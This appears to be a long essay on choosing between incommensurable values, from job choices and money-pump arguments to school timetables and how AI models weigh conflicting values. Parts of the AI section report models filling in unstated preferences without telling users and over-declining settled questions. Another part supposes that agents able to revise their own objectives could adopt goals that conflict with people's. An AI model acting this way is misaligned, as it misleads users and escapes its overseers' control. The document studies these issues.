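Economists can object that setting a constraint implicitly weights the values. Someone who insists on 5 for family time gives up some usefulness to get it, which implies a rate of exchange between the two. In many problems the equivalence is exact. If the undominated options form a smooth curve with diminishing returns, the best option within a limit also maximises a weighted sum, and the slope of the curve at that point gives the relative weights.

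On the job table, however, no weights reproduce a minimum of 5, because it selects Researcher, which never has the highest weighted sum.

The objector can replace the weighted sum with another score, such as usefulness minus 100 points for any job below the limit. This reproduces the constraint exactly, but is a strange account of what most people value, because it makes the step from 4.9 to 5 worth more than any amount of usefulness and the step from 5 to 5.1 worth nothing. Some limits are this sharp, such as a promise to be home by a certain hour. But someone who chose a limit for convenience should look at the options that narrowly miss it.

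Limits and weights can also lead to different choices when a new option appears. Among the four jobs, Teacher is the choice under either a minimum of 6 for family time or equal weights. If a fifth job scores 10 for usefulness and 4 for family time, it beats Teacher by 14 to 13 under equal weights, but the minimum rules it out and Teacher remains the choice. The right method depends on whether the person meant to protect a certain amount of family time or to trade it for usefulness at a fixed rate.

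The objection applies more strongly to setting the limits. Papalexopoulos and colleagues argue that policymakers can discuss target outcomes more usefully than weights, which mix "apples & oranges". That seems right, since a committee member can picture an organ travelling 175 miles more easily than a 10% weight. But when the limits can't all be met, their method selects the policy that comes closest, and it may need weights to determine which limit to relax. Even when every limit can be met, a committee that sees how each one worsens other outcomes is judging a trade-off. It has to make that judgement only for the policies in front of it, without committing to the same rate of exchange elsewhere.

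## Choosing when no option is best

With the Clerk job gone, the person has to choose among Teacher, Surgeon and Researcher. If they think any weight on usefulness from 0.4 to 0.7 is reasonable, no job is best at every weight they accept. They have to decide which jobs they may reasonably take, and then settle on one.

### Two rules for an incomplete ranking

Under the *unanimity rule*, the person may take any maximal option, meaning any job that no single rival beats at every permissible weight. Researcher qualifies because it beats Teacher at weights above 2/3 and Surgeon at weights below 1/2.

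The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, that people should choose only an option that is best at some permissible weight. Teacher is best at weights below 4/7 and Surgeon at weights above it, so Levi's rule excludes Researcher.

| Job | Score at 0.4 | Score at 4/7 | Score at 0.7 | Largest shortfall from the best job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 6.60 | 6.43 | 6.30 | 0.90 |
| Surgeon | 5.40 | 6.43 | 7.20 | 1.20 |
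| Researcher | 5.80 | 6.14 | 6.40 | 0.80 |

One argument for Levi's rule is that, whatever weight the person eventually settles on, some other job will be better than Researcher. Tossing a coin between Teacher and Surgeon also gives a higher average score than Researcher at every permissible weight, so someone who judges gambles by their averages should prefer the coin toss to Researcher.

The table also supports unanimity. Researcher never falls more than 0.8 points short of the best job, while Teacher can fall 0.9 short and Surgeon 1.2, so Researcher is the safest compromise for someone who can't settle on a weight. It is also odd that Levi's rule lets the person take Researcher if the only other offer is Teacher or Surgeon, but not if they have all three offers, even though neither rival is better than Researcher.

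Levi's rule seems better for someone who trusts the scores and expects to settle on a weight later. Unanimity is safer for someone who doubts that a weighted sum describes their values, since a different formula can rank Researcher first.

### The money-pump argument

When only two jobs are on offer, the two rules agree, and both face the same objection. Suppose the person holds the improved Surgeon post, with a family score of 3.5 instead of 3, and a recruiter offers to swap it for the Teacher post. Neither job is better, so both rules allow the person to accept. The recruiter then offers to swap the Teacher post for the plain Surgeon post, and the rules again allow the person to accept. After both swaps, the person has lost half a point on the family score and gained nothing.

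A *money pump* is a series of trades in which someone gives up something for nothing, despite knowing the trades in advance. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the first example, from 1955. A professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate post at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant post at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each swap, and after three swaps the professor has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

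The professor prefers to make every swap, whereas the job-seeker is free to refuse both. Gustafsson accepts that a recruiter could not reliably profit from this scheme. But he argues that a rational person would never complete such a series of trades, so something must be wrong with one of the choices or with the preferences behind them.

One reply is that a person who has traded away the improved Surgeon post should remember this and refuse the plain one. Gustafsson answers that the improved post is now a sunk cost. It is no longer available, so it should not affect a choice between Teacher and the plain Surgeon post.

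Another reply is that the person should plan ahead and refuse the first swap. Gustafsson agrees, since that swap cannot lead to anything better than the improved post and might lead to something worse. But he has designed a longer series of offers in which this caution is itself costly. In terms of the jobs, the person starts with the improved Surgeon post (family score 3.5) and knows that these offers will come:

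| Offer | If they accept | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surgeon with a family score of 3 | They get offer 2 |
| 2 | Surgeon with a family score of 2.5 | They get offer 3 |
| 3 | Teacher with a family score of 7 | They get offer 4 |
| 4 | Teacher with a family score of 6.5 | They keep the original post |

Every Surgeon post in the table is unranked against every Teacher post. Working backwards, the person reasons as follows:

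1. At offer 4, they might choose either job.
2. At offer 3, refusing could therefore leave them with the worse Teacher post and could not lead to anything better than the Teacher post on offer. They would accept.
3. At offer 2, the choice is really between Surgeon at 2.5 and Teacher at 7. They might choose either.
4. At offer 1, refusing could therefore leave them with Surgeon at 2.5 and could not lead to anything better than Surgeon at 3. They accept.

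The cautious person ends up with a family score of 3, although refusing all four offers would have kept it at 3.5.

They could avoid this loss by planning to refuse every offer and sticking to the plan. Wlodek Rabinowicz has suggested that people follow a plan as long as they do not prefer to abandon it. Gustafsson concedes that his argument would fail if rationality required this, but he sees nothing irrational in abandoning the plan at offer 4. The person doesn't rank the original post above the Teacher post on offer, and Gustafsson thinks that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to keep to it.

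This answer is not a convincing criticism of people who do keep to their plans. Ignoring sunk costs is good advice when the past would otherwise lead someone to take a worse option. Here the person ranks neither remaining job above the other, so basing the choice on the past does not leave them worse off by their own standards. They can follow the rule of never taking a job worse than one they have already turned down or given up. Someone who refuses offer 1 will then also refuse offer 2, and someone who refuses offer 3 will also refuse offer 4. Knowing this, they have no reason to accept offer 1 as a precaution.

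Other writers have defended incomplete preferences. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, considers someone who cannot compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari, and argues that people with such preferences can still make a series of choices rationally. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions, and calls one of the crucial ones "likely false".

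Even if Gustafsson is right, his argument is only a reason to be consistent over time. It does not show that one job was better all along. A person who picked a weight of 0.55 by rolling dice and always kept to it would be safe from these trades. They would refuse to swap the improved Surgeon post, which scores 6.53, for Teacher, which scores 6.45.

### Hare's two boxes

Incomplete rankings cause a different problem when people don't know which option leads to which outcome. In *Take the sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare used preferences that stay incomplete when one option becomes slightly better to construct a puzzle. *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents it with two closed boxes called Larger and Regular. A fair coin toss determined which box holds a voucher for a skiing holiday and which holds a prize that the person cannot rank against skiing, such as a beach holiday. Larger also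 contains a dollar.

There is a simple argument for taking Larger. Each box gives the same chance of each holiday, and Larger adds a dollar.

But suppose the person could look inside. If the coin landed heads, they would see skiing and a dollar in one box and the beach in the other. A dollar is too little to settle that choice, so they would have no preference. The same is true if it landed tails. They therefore know that they would not prefer Larger if they could see inside, so it seems odd to insist on it now.

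*Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) argues for comparing the chances each box offers, even when the person can't compare all the prizes. By that standard Larger is better, because it offers the same chance of each holiday as Regular and adds a dollar to every prize. Larger is also better if the person scores the boxes with a range of weights, since the dollar raises its average score at every weight.

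Taking Larger seems right. The second argument shows that more information would remove the person's reason to prefer Larger, but they do not have that information. Suppose two hospitals assign trainees by lot to a laboratory or a ward, with the same odds at each hospital, and a trainee cannot rank the two kinds of work. If one hospital pays slightly more, the trainee should choose it, even though the extra pay would not settle a direct choice between the laboratory and the ward.

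### Picking, committing and specifying

In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished *picking* from choosing. A person chooses when they have a reason to favour one option, and picks when they have none, such as when they take one of several identical tins from a shelf. Gustafsson applies the distinction to incommensurable options as well as to equally good options.

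Picking is quick, and picking a maximal option cannot be a mistake if the ranking really has a gap. Picking can go wrong when the person picks afresh each time the same options return, because they may make both of the recruiter's swaps. For a large decision, picking may also feel like leaving one's life to chance.

Ruth Chang's alternative is *commitment*. She argues that when a person's existing reasons do not favour either job, they can put their will behind one and so create a new reason for it. Someone who commits to teaching then has more reason to teach than someone who drifts into it. Chang allows this only when the existing reasons do not settle the choice, so a person cannot make a plainly worse job better by committing to it.

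Gustafsson's objection to sticking to plans applies here too, since he denies that a past decision provides a reason by itself. But a commitment usually changes more than the person's mind. After five years, a teacher has skills, colleagues and pupils who rely on them, which are ordinary reasons to stay. Chang's claim is hardest to defend in the first few minutes after a commitment, when only the person's mind has changed.

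Henry Richardson recommends *specifying* one's aims further. The person asks what they want family time for, rather than how much of it a point of usefulness is worth. They might realise that they want to be home for the evening meal while their children are young. If teaching allows this and surgery does not, they have a reason to choose Teacher without setting a weight. Specification can also favour surgery, for example if by "being useful" they turn out to mean treating people who would otherwise die.

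Someone who already wants a job may describe their aims to fit it. Richardson's safeguard is to check that the new description makes sense alongside the person's other aims, though several descriptions may pass. Specification still seems worth trying first, because it can reveal something about what the person values. When it stops helping, the person can simply pick a holiday, but a career calls for commitment because it goes badly if they reconsider it every month.

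### Levitt's coin tosses

*Heads or Tails* (2020), by the economist Steven Levitt, reports how people fared after letting chance settle major decisions. In January 2013 Levitt opened a website that tossed a virtual coin for people struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. Here, "heads" means the coin recommended a change. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses and surveyed people two and six months later. About 30% also named a friend or relative who could confirm what they had done.

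Many people followed the coin. Two months later, those who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely to have made a change than those who got tails. The difference was 11 points for important decisions and 36 for less important ones, such as whether to go on a diet.

People who made a change were happier afterwards, but they also differed from the others in age, income and other ways. Levitt therefore compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, since only chance separated these groups. He divided the difference in their average happiness by the difference in the share who had made a change. For important decisions, he estimated that making a change raised happiness at six months by about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale, with a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 3.4. Because the coin changed only about one important decision in nine, the heads and tails groups differed by only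 about a quarter of a point.

At two months the estimated effect on happiness was 0.6 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Less important decisions had no clear effect at either time. Estimates for single questions, such as whether to quit a job, were even less certain. Quitting appeared to add 5.2 points, but the range was 0.7 to 9.7.

Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about major changes. In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), he recommends choosing change whenever you cannot decide. There are several reasons to be careful with this advice:

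- The participants were mostly young, male and well educated, and many were fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* work.
- Only 8,159 people completed the six-month survey, partly because the project ended before some surveys were due. Levitt thinks those who obeyed the coin were probably more likely to reply, which would exaggerate its influence on decisions. He saw less reason to expect a strong bias in the effect on happiness.
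- The calculation assumes that the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did. But someone who stays in a job after a coin has told them to leave may feel worse about staying.

The study also measured happiness, which is only one of the things people care about. A person who leaves a demanding but useful job may be happier and do less good, so the two choices could still be incommensurable overall. The advice to choose change also does not help someone choose between Teacher and Surgeon if both would be new. Levitt excluded questions such as which college to attend from his happiness estimates because they had no status quo to compare with.

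### Judges and the case for consistency

When a public official chooses between incommensurable options, the choice affects other people. In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein criticise unwanted variation in human judgement, such as different sentences for similar crimes. Tasioulas replies that some of this variation may be acceptable. He says that *Noise* treats bail decisions mainly as predictions of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, and gives too little attention to the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused person's dependants. If these values conflict and no single decision is best, two judges may reach different decisions without either being wrong.

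Tasioulas also argues that people rightly care about how officials reach a decision. A patient may not mind whether a doctor or a machine diagnoses cancer, as long as the diagnosis is accurate, but a defendant has reason to want a sentence from a fellow citizen who can give intelligible reasons and answer for the decision. He adds that taking part in collective decisions affirms people's standing as free and equal members of a community, whether or not it improves the results.

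But when several decisions are acceptable, there is also a reason to be consistent. Suppose any sentence from three to five years is reasonable for a certain crime. One offender gets three years and another, whose case is the same in every relevant respect, gets five because a different judge was on duty. Nobody can give the second offender a good reason for the extra two years. If every sentence in the range is equally defensible, the courts lose little by fixing one of them in advance, and offenders gain equal treatment and predictability. A wide range also makes prejudice hard to detect, because a judge could give one group five years and another three without imposing a single unreasonable sentence.

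Inconsistent decisions can make results worse on every value at once. One judge, who cares most about public safety, might detain a parent of three who has a 10% chance of reoffending. Another, who cares most about families, might release someone with no dependants who has a 30% chance. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but swapping them would detain the same number of people, reduce the expected crime and keep the parent with the children.

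Tasioulas recognises the demand to treat like cases alike, but says no one way of balancing it against human judgement is guaranteed to prove superior. For bail and sentencing, the case for consistency seems stronger when judges see the same facts and weigh them differently. His reply is stronger when judges appear inconsistent because they are responding to facts that the statistics leave out, such as a sick child at home. Judges can also be consistent without an algorithm, by following published guidelines and giving reasons for departing from them. His points about procedure then apply to who writes the guidelines and whether a defendant can challenge them.

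### Boston's school timetable

In 2017 Boston's public schools ran a competition to redesign their bus system. The winners were Dimitris Bertsimas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who also worked on the liver simulations, and two MIT doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), by the law professor Ellen P. Goodman, reports that their new routes removed nearly 50 buses and saved the district an estimated $3–5 million a year.

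The team then worked on school start times. The two problems are linked, because the start times determine which buses the district needs and when. According to The Regulatory Review, the program could search about 10¹²⁰ possibilities in half an hour. The district wanted several things from the timetable:

- later starts for high-school students, who need the sleep
- earlier finishes for young children, so that they could get home before dark
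- suitable arrangements for children with special needs
- lower transport costs
- a fairer distribution of good start times among racial groups

Under the old timetable, a start between 8 and 9 a.m. was the most common only among white students, and just 39% of them had one. The new timetable gave about 54% of students in every major group a start in that hour. It could also have saved up to $15 million. But it changed the start times of 84% of schools, some by two hours or more.

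Officials and the MIT team had consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, but had not made clear how each family's schedule would change. When the district published the timetable in December 2017, some parents learned that their children's elementary school would start at 7.15 instead of 9.30. Others had children at several schools and faced as many as three bus schedules. Parents complained about lost sleep, the cost of after-school care and disruption to their work. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and protesters carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". Universal Hub's *BPS cancels start-time changes* describes a protest at a Christmas-tree lighting. The district withdrew the timetable about two weeks after the school committee voted unanimously for it.

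In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Joi Ito recalls co-signing a newspaper article that criticised the city's handling of the changes. He reconsidered after the designers showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of whom were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the school population. Ito came to think that most people would have accepted the timetable as better overall if they had understood its aims.

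The plan's opponents included civil-rights groups as well as privileged families. The NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice argued that lower-income households had less flexibility to adjust. QUEST, a Boston parents' group, published the objection that the decision was "not racially equitable". The timetable gave racial groups equal shares of the good start times, but a family that could not pay for childcare would find the same change harder than one that could.

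Goodman suggests that too many families may have found the change unacceptable, however well officials explained it. The designers could have rerun the program with more weight on keeping existing start times, but this would have made the timetable less fair by the district's measure. The program found a good timetable for one set of priorities, but the dispute was largely about what the priorities should be.

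More participation might have exposed this dispute earlier, but would not have guaranteed a fair result. Families who already had good start times had the most reason to defend them, and people with flexible jobs can attend meetings more easily. Ito points to *deliberative polling*, in which a representative sample of residents discusses a policy for several days. This would be fairer than counting whoever turned up to protest.

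Delarue and Martin later worked with Zhen Lian of Yale in San Francisco, where they applied what they had learned. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, reported in December 2025 that the team looked for timetables that were "good enough" instead of the best one. A simpler estimate of transport costs let them produce a timetable in tens of seconds. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand and gave officials a spreadsheet where they could tick the constraints they wanted and see the best timetables that met them. Delarue concluded from Boston that optimisation matters, but that it matters more to let people who know the schools explore what is possible and work out what they want.

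San Francisco adopted three start times for the 2021–22 school year, 7.50, 8.40 and 9.30, and saved nearly $5.5 million a year on transport. A survey a year later suggested that most elementary-school parents and staff approved. The spreadsheet may not be the only reason for these results. A new California law required later starts for older students, and families already expected to rebuild their routines when schools reopened after the pandemic closures.

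## How AI systems handle choices between conflicting values

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, as reported in the community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Establishing that the proof was correct did not require anyone to weigh one value against another.

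Models do worse on some tasks where success is a matter of expert opinion. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs that experts had also judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reran the test and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

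AI systems seem able to exercise some kinds of judgement as well as calculate. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments, which a separate coding agent ran, and drew the conclusions. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts. Choosing a promising experiment takes judgement, but researchers can measure afterwards how well the experiments worked. They have no similar measurement for comparing two untried proposals, and two experts may disagree because one cares more about originality and the other about practicality.

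A model also gets no credit on a test like TASTE for concluding, perhaps correctly, that neither proposal is better. How often AI systems pick the experts' favourite therefore doesn't show whether they can recognise such cases.

### Why an optimiser can miss a hard choice

Kangyu Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify *hard choices*, meaning choices between incommensurable options. An agent that maximises a combined score ranks every pair of options, so it never treats any pair as incommensurable. An agent that computes the Pareto set keeps both options in a choice between becoming a teacher and becoming a surgeon, but it also keeps both in a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because the cake is better on one value. No later step lets the agent distinguish the first choice, which is hard, from the second, which is easy.

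Measuring an agent's confidence does not show whether two options are incommensurable. The agent may give each option a 50% chance of being the right choice because it lacks information, because the options are equally good, or because they are incommensurable.

Wang describes several practical consequences. Even if every expert agreed that several ways of weighing fairness against efficiency were permissible, a system with one fixed set of weights would misrepresent their view. A system that learns from people's choices may mistake an arbitrary pick for a preference. People may also distrust an agent that never finds any choice hard, as they would distrust a student who found it easy to choose between joining the wartime resistance and caring for his mother.

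The argument from trust is the weakest of these, because an agent can appear to struggle with a choice without handling it any better. Wang also accepts that people have long used ordinary software that cannot identify hard choices. He thinks the problem matters more for AI agents because they handle a wider range of decisions with less supervision.

In Wang's sense, an agent resolves a hard choice only if it comes to prefer one option through deliberation, so identifying the choice as hard would not be enough. A person can resolve one by reconsidering what they want, but Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI agent revise its objectives in a comparable way. Some programs change their own reward functions, but only under higher-level rules that people designed. He relies here on expert opinion, not proof. He also doubts that such an ability would be desirable, since an agent that can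 change its objectives may adopt ones that conflict with people's.

### Goodman's limit and the case of fair hiring

Goodman argued in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, that AI cannot resolve hard choices because machine learning always needs an objective function and no objective function can represent a hard choice. He also argued that people should not delegate hard choices to AI.

His main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and has to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and some of them conflict. Suppose an algorithm rates each candidate as either 80% or 20% likely to be suitable for a job.

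| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable candidates | 50 | 32 |
| Candidates scoring 80% | 50, of whom 40 are suitable | 20, of whom 16 are suitable |
| Candidates scoring 20% | 50, of whom 10 are suitable | 80, of whom 16 are suitable |
| Average score of suitable candidates | 68% | 50% |

In both groups, four in five candidates who score 80% are suitable, and so are one in five who score 20%, so the scores are equally accurate for both. But suitable candidates in Group B get lower scores on average than suitable candidates in Group A. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that such conflicts are unavoidable except in special cases, such as when both groups have the same share of suitable candidates or the predictions are perfect. Goodman concludes that the definitions of fairness are on a par, so people must commit to one before an AI system can apply it.

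The proof shows that the definitions conflict, but not that they are incommensurable. An employer might have good reasons to think one kind of fairness matters more in hiring than another.

The argument about objective functions also has a gap, because the number that guides training measures how well a program does its task, and that task need not be scoring the options. For example, a developer could train a program to sort pairs of jobs into four groups: first job better, second job better, equally good, and incommensurable. Training would minimise a single number, the share of pairs put in the wrong group, but the finished program could still classify Teacher and Surgeon as incommensurable. Goodman's limit therefore applies only to systems whose objective function scores the options themselves.

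Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022) argue more optimistically that an algorithm can compare very different things when some overall value covers both. For example, it could compare two jobs by how good each is as a career. The algorithm may need to allow parity as a possible result.

### Chang's case for human commitment

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang agrees with Goodman that current technology leaves no room for hard choices, but she wants engineers to redesign it. In her view, a machine that makes choices for people should recognise when options are on a par and ask a person to choose between them.

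Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a talk she gave in February 2025. She accepted that a machine could predict how a person would commit, but argued that human and machine values would drift apart if the person never actually made the commitment. On her theory, only the commitment itself creates a new reason.

Someone who rejects that theory can still see a use for asking, because the question may lead the job-seeker to specify their aims in a way that isn't in any record of their past choices.

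Wang criticises both philosophers for not engaging with language models. Someone can ask an advanced model whether a choice is hard and get a good account of which option is better in which respect. This ability does not fit easily with the claim that current AI has no place for hard choices.

### Language models as advisers

Wang does not apply his argument about optimisers directly to language models. He says that a model recommending a holiday in Lisbon is predicting text in the role of a decision-maker and does not itself want good weather or lower prices. Developers do balance several aims, such as accuracy and harmlessness, but they use reward scores that settle the trade-offs during training.

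For someone who wants advice, whether the model can detect when their values do not settle a decision matters more than whether it is really choosing. Wang accepts that developers could in principle train a model to predict which choices people find incommensurable. He doubts this is practical, because few people know the concept and a small group of experts would not represent everyone else.

This objection seems too strong. Most people could take the small-improvement test without knowing its name or having any training in philosophy, though it would require more questions than an ordinary survey and some answers would change from day to day.

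*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested the simpler skill of noticing when a person's stated preferences do not settle a question. Suppose someone likes apples best, then bananas, then cherries, then dates. That ranking does not reveal whether they would prefer an apple and a date to a banana and a cherry. All four models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, nearly always ranked such sets by their best item, even when one set held a single item and the other held twenty. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption.

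Hosseini and colleagues also tried offering "there is not enough information to decide" as a possible answer. On some tasks, models then recognised more of the questions that the stated preferences left unsettled, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet also began to choose this answer when the preferences did settle the question.

These gaps came from missing information, and the person might have a clear preference they had not stated. But a model that fills in a missing preference without telling the user may do the same with a missing weight. If someone asks for the best of the four jobs without saying how much family time matters to them, the model should ask, or show how the answer depends on that weight.

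### Difficult choices with predictable answers

In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025) gave language models a test that psychologists designed for people. In one scenario, the head of a company can afford to make a factory safer for workers or to reduce its pollution, but not both. This is a *tragic* trade-off, because each option sacrifices something that many people regard as sacred. In a *taboo* trade-off, a sacred value such as safety conflicts with an ordinary one such as profit. In a *routine* trade-off, such as higher pay against a shorter commute, neither value is sacred.

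In April 2025, researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 15 times each. The models rated taboo trade-offs as easy, with an average difficulty of 2.3, and chose the sacred value every time. They rated tragic trade-offs 4.7 on average and routine ones 4.9, whereas people find tragic trade-offs clearly harder. GPT-4o's ratings followed the human order in 13 of 15 trials, and Claude's in only one.

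The models rated the tragic trade-offs as difficult but nearly always resolved them the same way. The Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity — then ignore it* reports that they favoured the worker-safety option in almost 87% of trials, while people in earlier research split about evenly. Hubbard and colleagues see this as a reason for distrust, because the models describe a difficulty that their choices do not reflect.

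That conclusion is open to question. A person can find a choice painful and still make it the same way every time. An even split among many people also does not show that each was undecided, because half may firmly favour safety and half the environment. Running one model 15 times is more like asking one person 15 times than asking 15 people. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, so newer ones may behave differently.

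Uniform recommendations could still be a problem when millions of people use the same few models. If either option is reasonable, recommending worker safety to any one company is not a mistake, but if every company followed that advice, they would all neglect the other option. The Ash Center reports that the researchers recommend that models alert users to competing values instead of giving confident answers.

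### One ranking or several

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a single utility score to each outcome. They found that the models' preferences were largely coherent, and more so in larger models. If that is right, a model behaves roughly as though it had one objective function, even though no programmer wrote one.

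Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, challenge the assumption of a single ranking. They asked seven models with downloadable weights to compare pairs of items from four sets of 50. The models had to choose which person a runaway car should sacrifice in a moral dilemma, which joke was funnier, which city had more people or which radioactive isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings and presented each pair in both orders.

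Some of the answers were circular. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A model with a single ranking could produce a few such cycles through occasional random errors. But if it picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Chawla and colleagues tested this condition and found that the models broke it too often for random error to explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

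Several rankings, each consistent on its own, can produce a cycle when a model switches between them, much as three criteria did for May's students. If a model uses each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time, it will pick A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Chawla and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed up to five rankings. In most cases it predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did, and often better.

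They also estimated the effective number of rankings behind each model's answers, giving more weight to rankings the model used more often. The table leaves out one model because its fit for the moral dilemmas was unreliable.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.2 |
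| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 4.9 |

The rankings may not represent different sets of values inside one model, although human answers to the moral dilemmas seem to reflect different sets of values. The most common human ranking, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives.

The cities have only one correct order, yet several models' answers took more than one ranking to explain. OLMo 3 7B's answers took more rankings for the cities than for the moral dilemmas. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking put it 41st of the 50 cities, and two other rankings put it third. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", meaning repeated mistakes about particular items. The moral rankings could therefore reflect confusion as well as conflicting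 values. The researchers also note that their method cannot distinguish several rankings from errors that are correlated across items.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because a single set of scores can fit most of a model's choices and still fail to explain the cycles. Gemma 4 31B, the most consistent model in the table, also fits the earlier finding that larger models can be more coherent. However, neither study shows whether a model can recognise incommensurable options, because both infer a model's preferences from which of two options it picks. A model that switches between rankings still gives a definite answer each time, and the user sees only that answer.

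### Conflicting rules and real conversations

AI companies write specifications for how their models should behave, and the principles in them can conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) compared twelve leading models on generated scenarios in which a model could not satisfy two legitimate principles at once. The models' responses differed significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. Strong disagreement often pointed to a problem in a specification, such as two principles that contradicted each other or wording with more than one reasonable interpretation.

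Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but it does not identify the cause. Better drafting can remove an ambiguity, but not a real conflict between values such as respecting someone's choices and protecting them from harm. The drafters can still decide which value should take priority in a given kind of case.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of real conversations with earlier versions of Claude and identified 3,307 values in its responses. Some, such as transparency, appeared in many settings, while others depended on the subject, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice and historical accuracy in discussions of controversial events. A fixed set of weights on these values is unlikely to describe such behaviour well. This is not necessarily a fault, since a good human adviser also emphasises different things in different conversations.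 But a list of the values a model expresses does not show what it gives up when two conflict.

### Reward models that must agree

Wang suggests building an agent with several reward models, each of which scores the options using a different permissible set of weights. If the same option scores highest in every model, the agent chooses it. Otherwise, the agent treats the choice as hard.

Four reward models could compare the jobs with weights of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on usefulness. All four would rank Teacher above Clerk. They would split evenly between Teacher and Surgeon, even if Surgeon's family score rose from 3 to 3.5. The agent would therefore pass the small-improvement test, which an agent with a single score cannot pass.

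The result depends on which reward models the designer includes. Without the one at 0.7, the other three would all score Teacher higher than Researcher, and the agent would no longer treat that choice as hard. The designer must therefore decide where the permissible range ends, just as they would have to choose the weight in an ordinary combined score. However, a range can reflect their judgement more accurately than a single number.

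A second difficulty is telling hard choices from ignorance. Wang says that engineers who test a plan against many possible weights usually assume that one set is correct but unknown, whereas his proposal assumes that none is uniquely correct. The calculation can be the same either way, so we cannot tell from the agent's output which assumption is true. Reward models that learn their weights from data may also disagree because some learned badly, much as DeepSeek-R1's rankings disagreed about Denver.

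Wang offers the design as a philosophical exploration and has not tested it. He expects it to be slower and need more computation than a single reward model. The extra computation is probably worthwhile for a few large decisions, such as choosing among organ allocation policies, but an agent that makes thousands of small decisions may gain little from it.

### Stopping to ask a person

Chang's *Parity Model* would have an AI system flag hard choices and let people settle them. The UK's AI Security Institute lists the project among its grants, under Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang of the University of Oxford. In *The Parity Model*, Oxford's Faculty of Law describes it as a one-year project using simplified "toy" models. In its recruitment example, the system compares candidates by the employer's criteria. When two candidates are on a par, it asks the hiring committee to clarify what matters most,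 and the answer also shapes later decisions. The team is also prototyping an app to help individuals identify and work through their own hard choices.

Oxford's Faculty of Law describes plans but gives no test results, so it is unclear how reliably the system identifies hard choices or whether people make better decisions with it. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (February 2026), Chang said the redesign would be expensive but necessary for alignment. She compared relying on an AI system's choices to following well-meaning parents in everything, where each choice may be acceptable but the person ends up living the life that someone else preferred.

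That comparison makes a good case for asking people about their own careers and relationships. It is less persuasive for choices that people would gladly delegate, such as which of two equally convenient trains to book. Asking also takes time. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and flags 10% of them, and each flagged decision takes someone five minutes, the work adds up to more than eight hours a day. People who face that many questions may start to approve whatever the system suggests.

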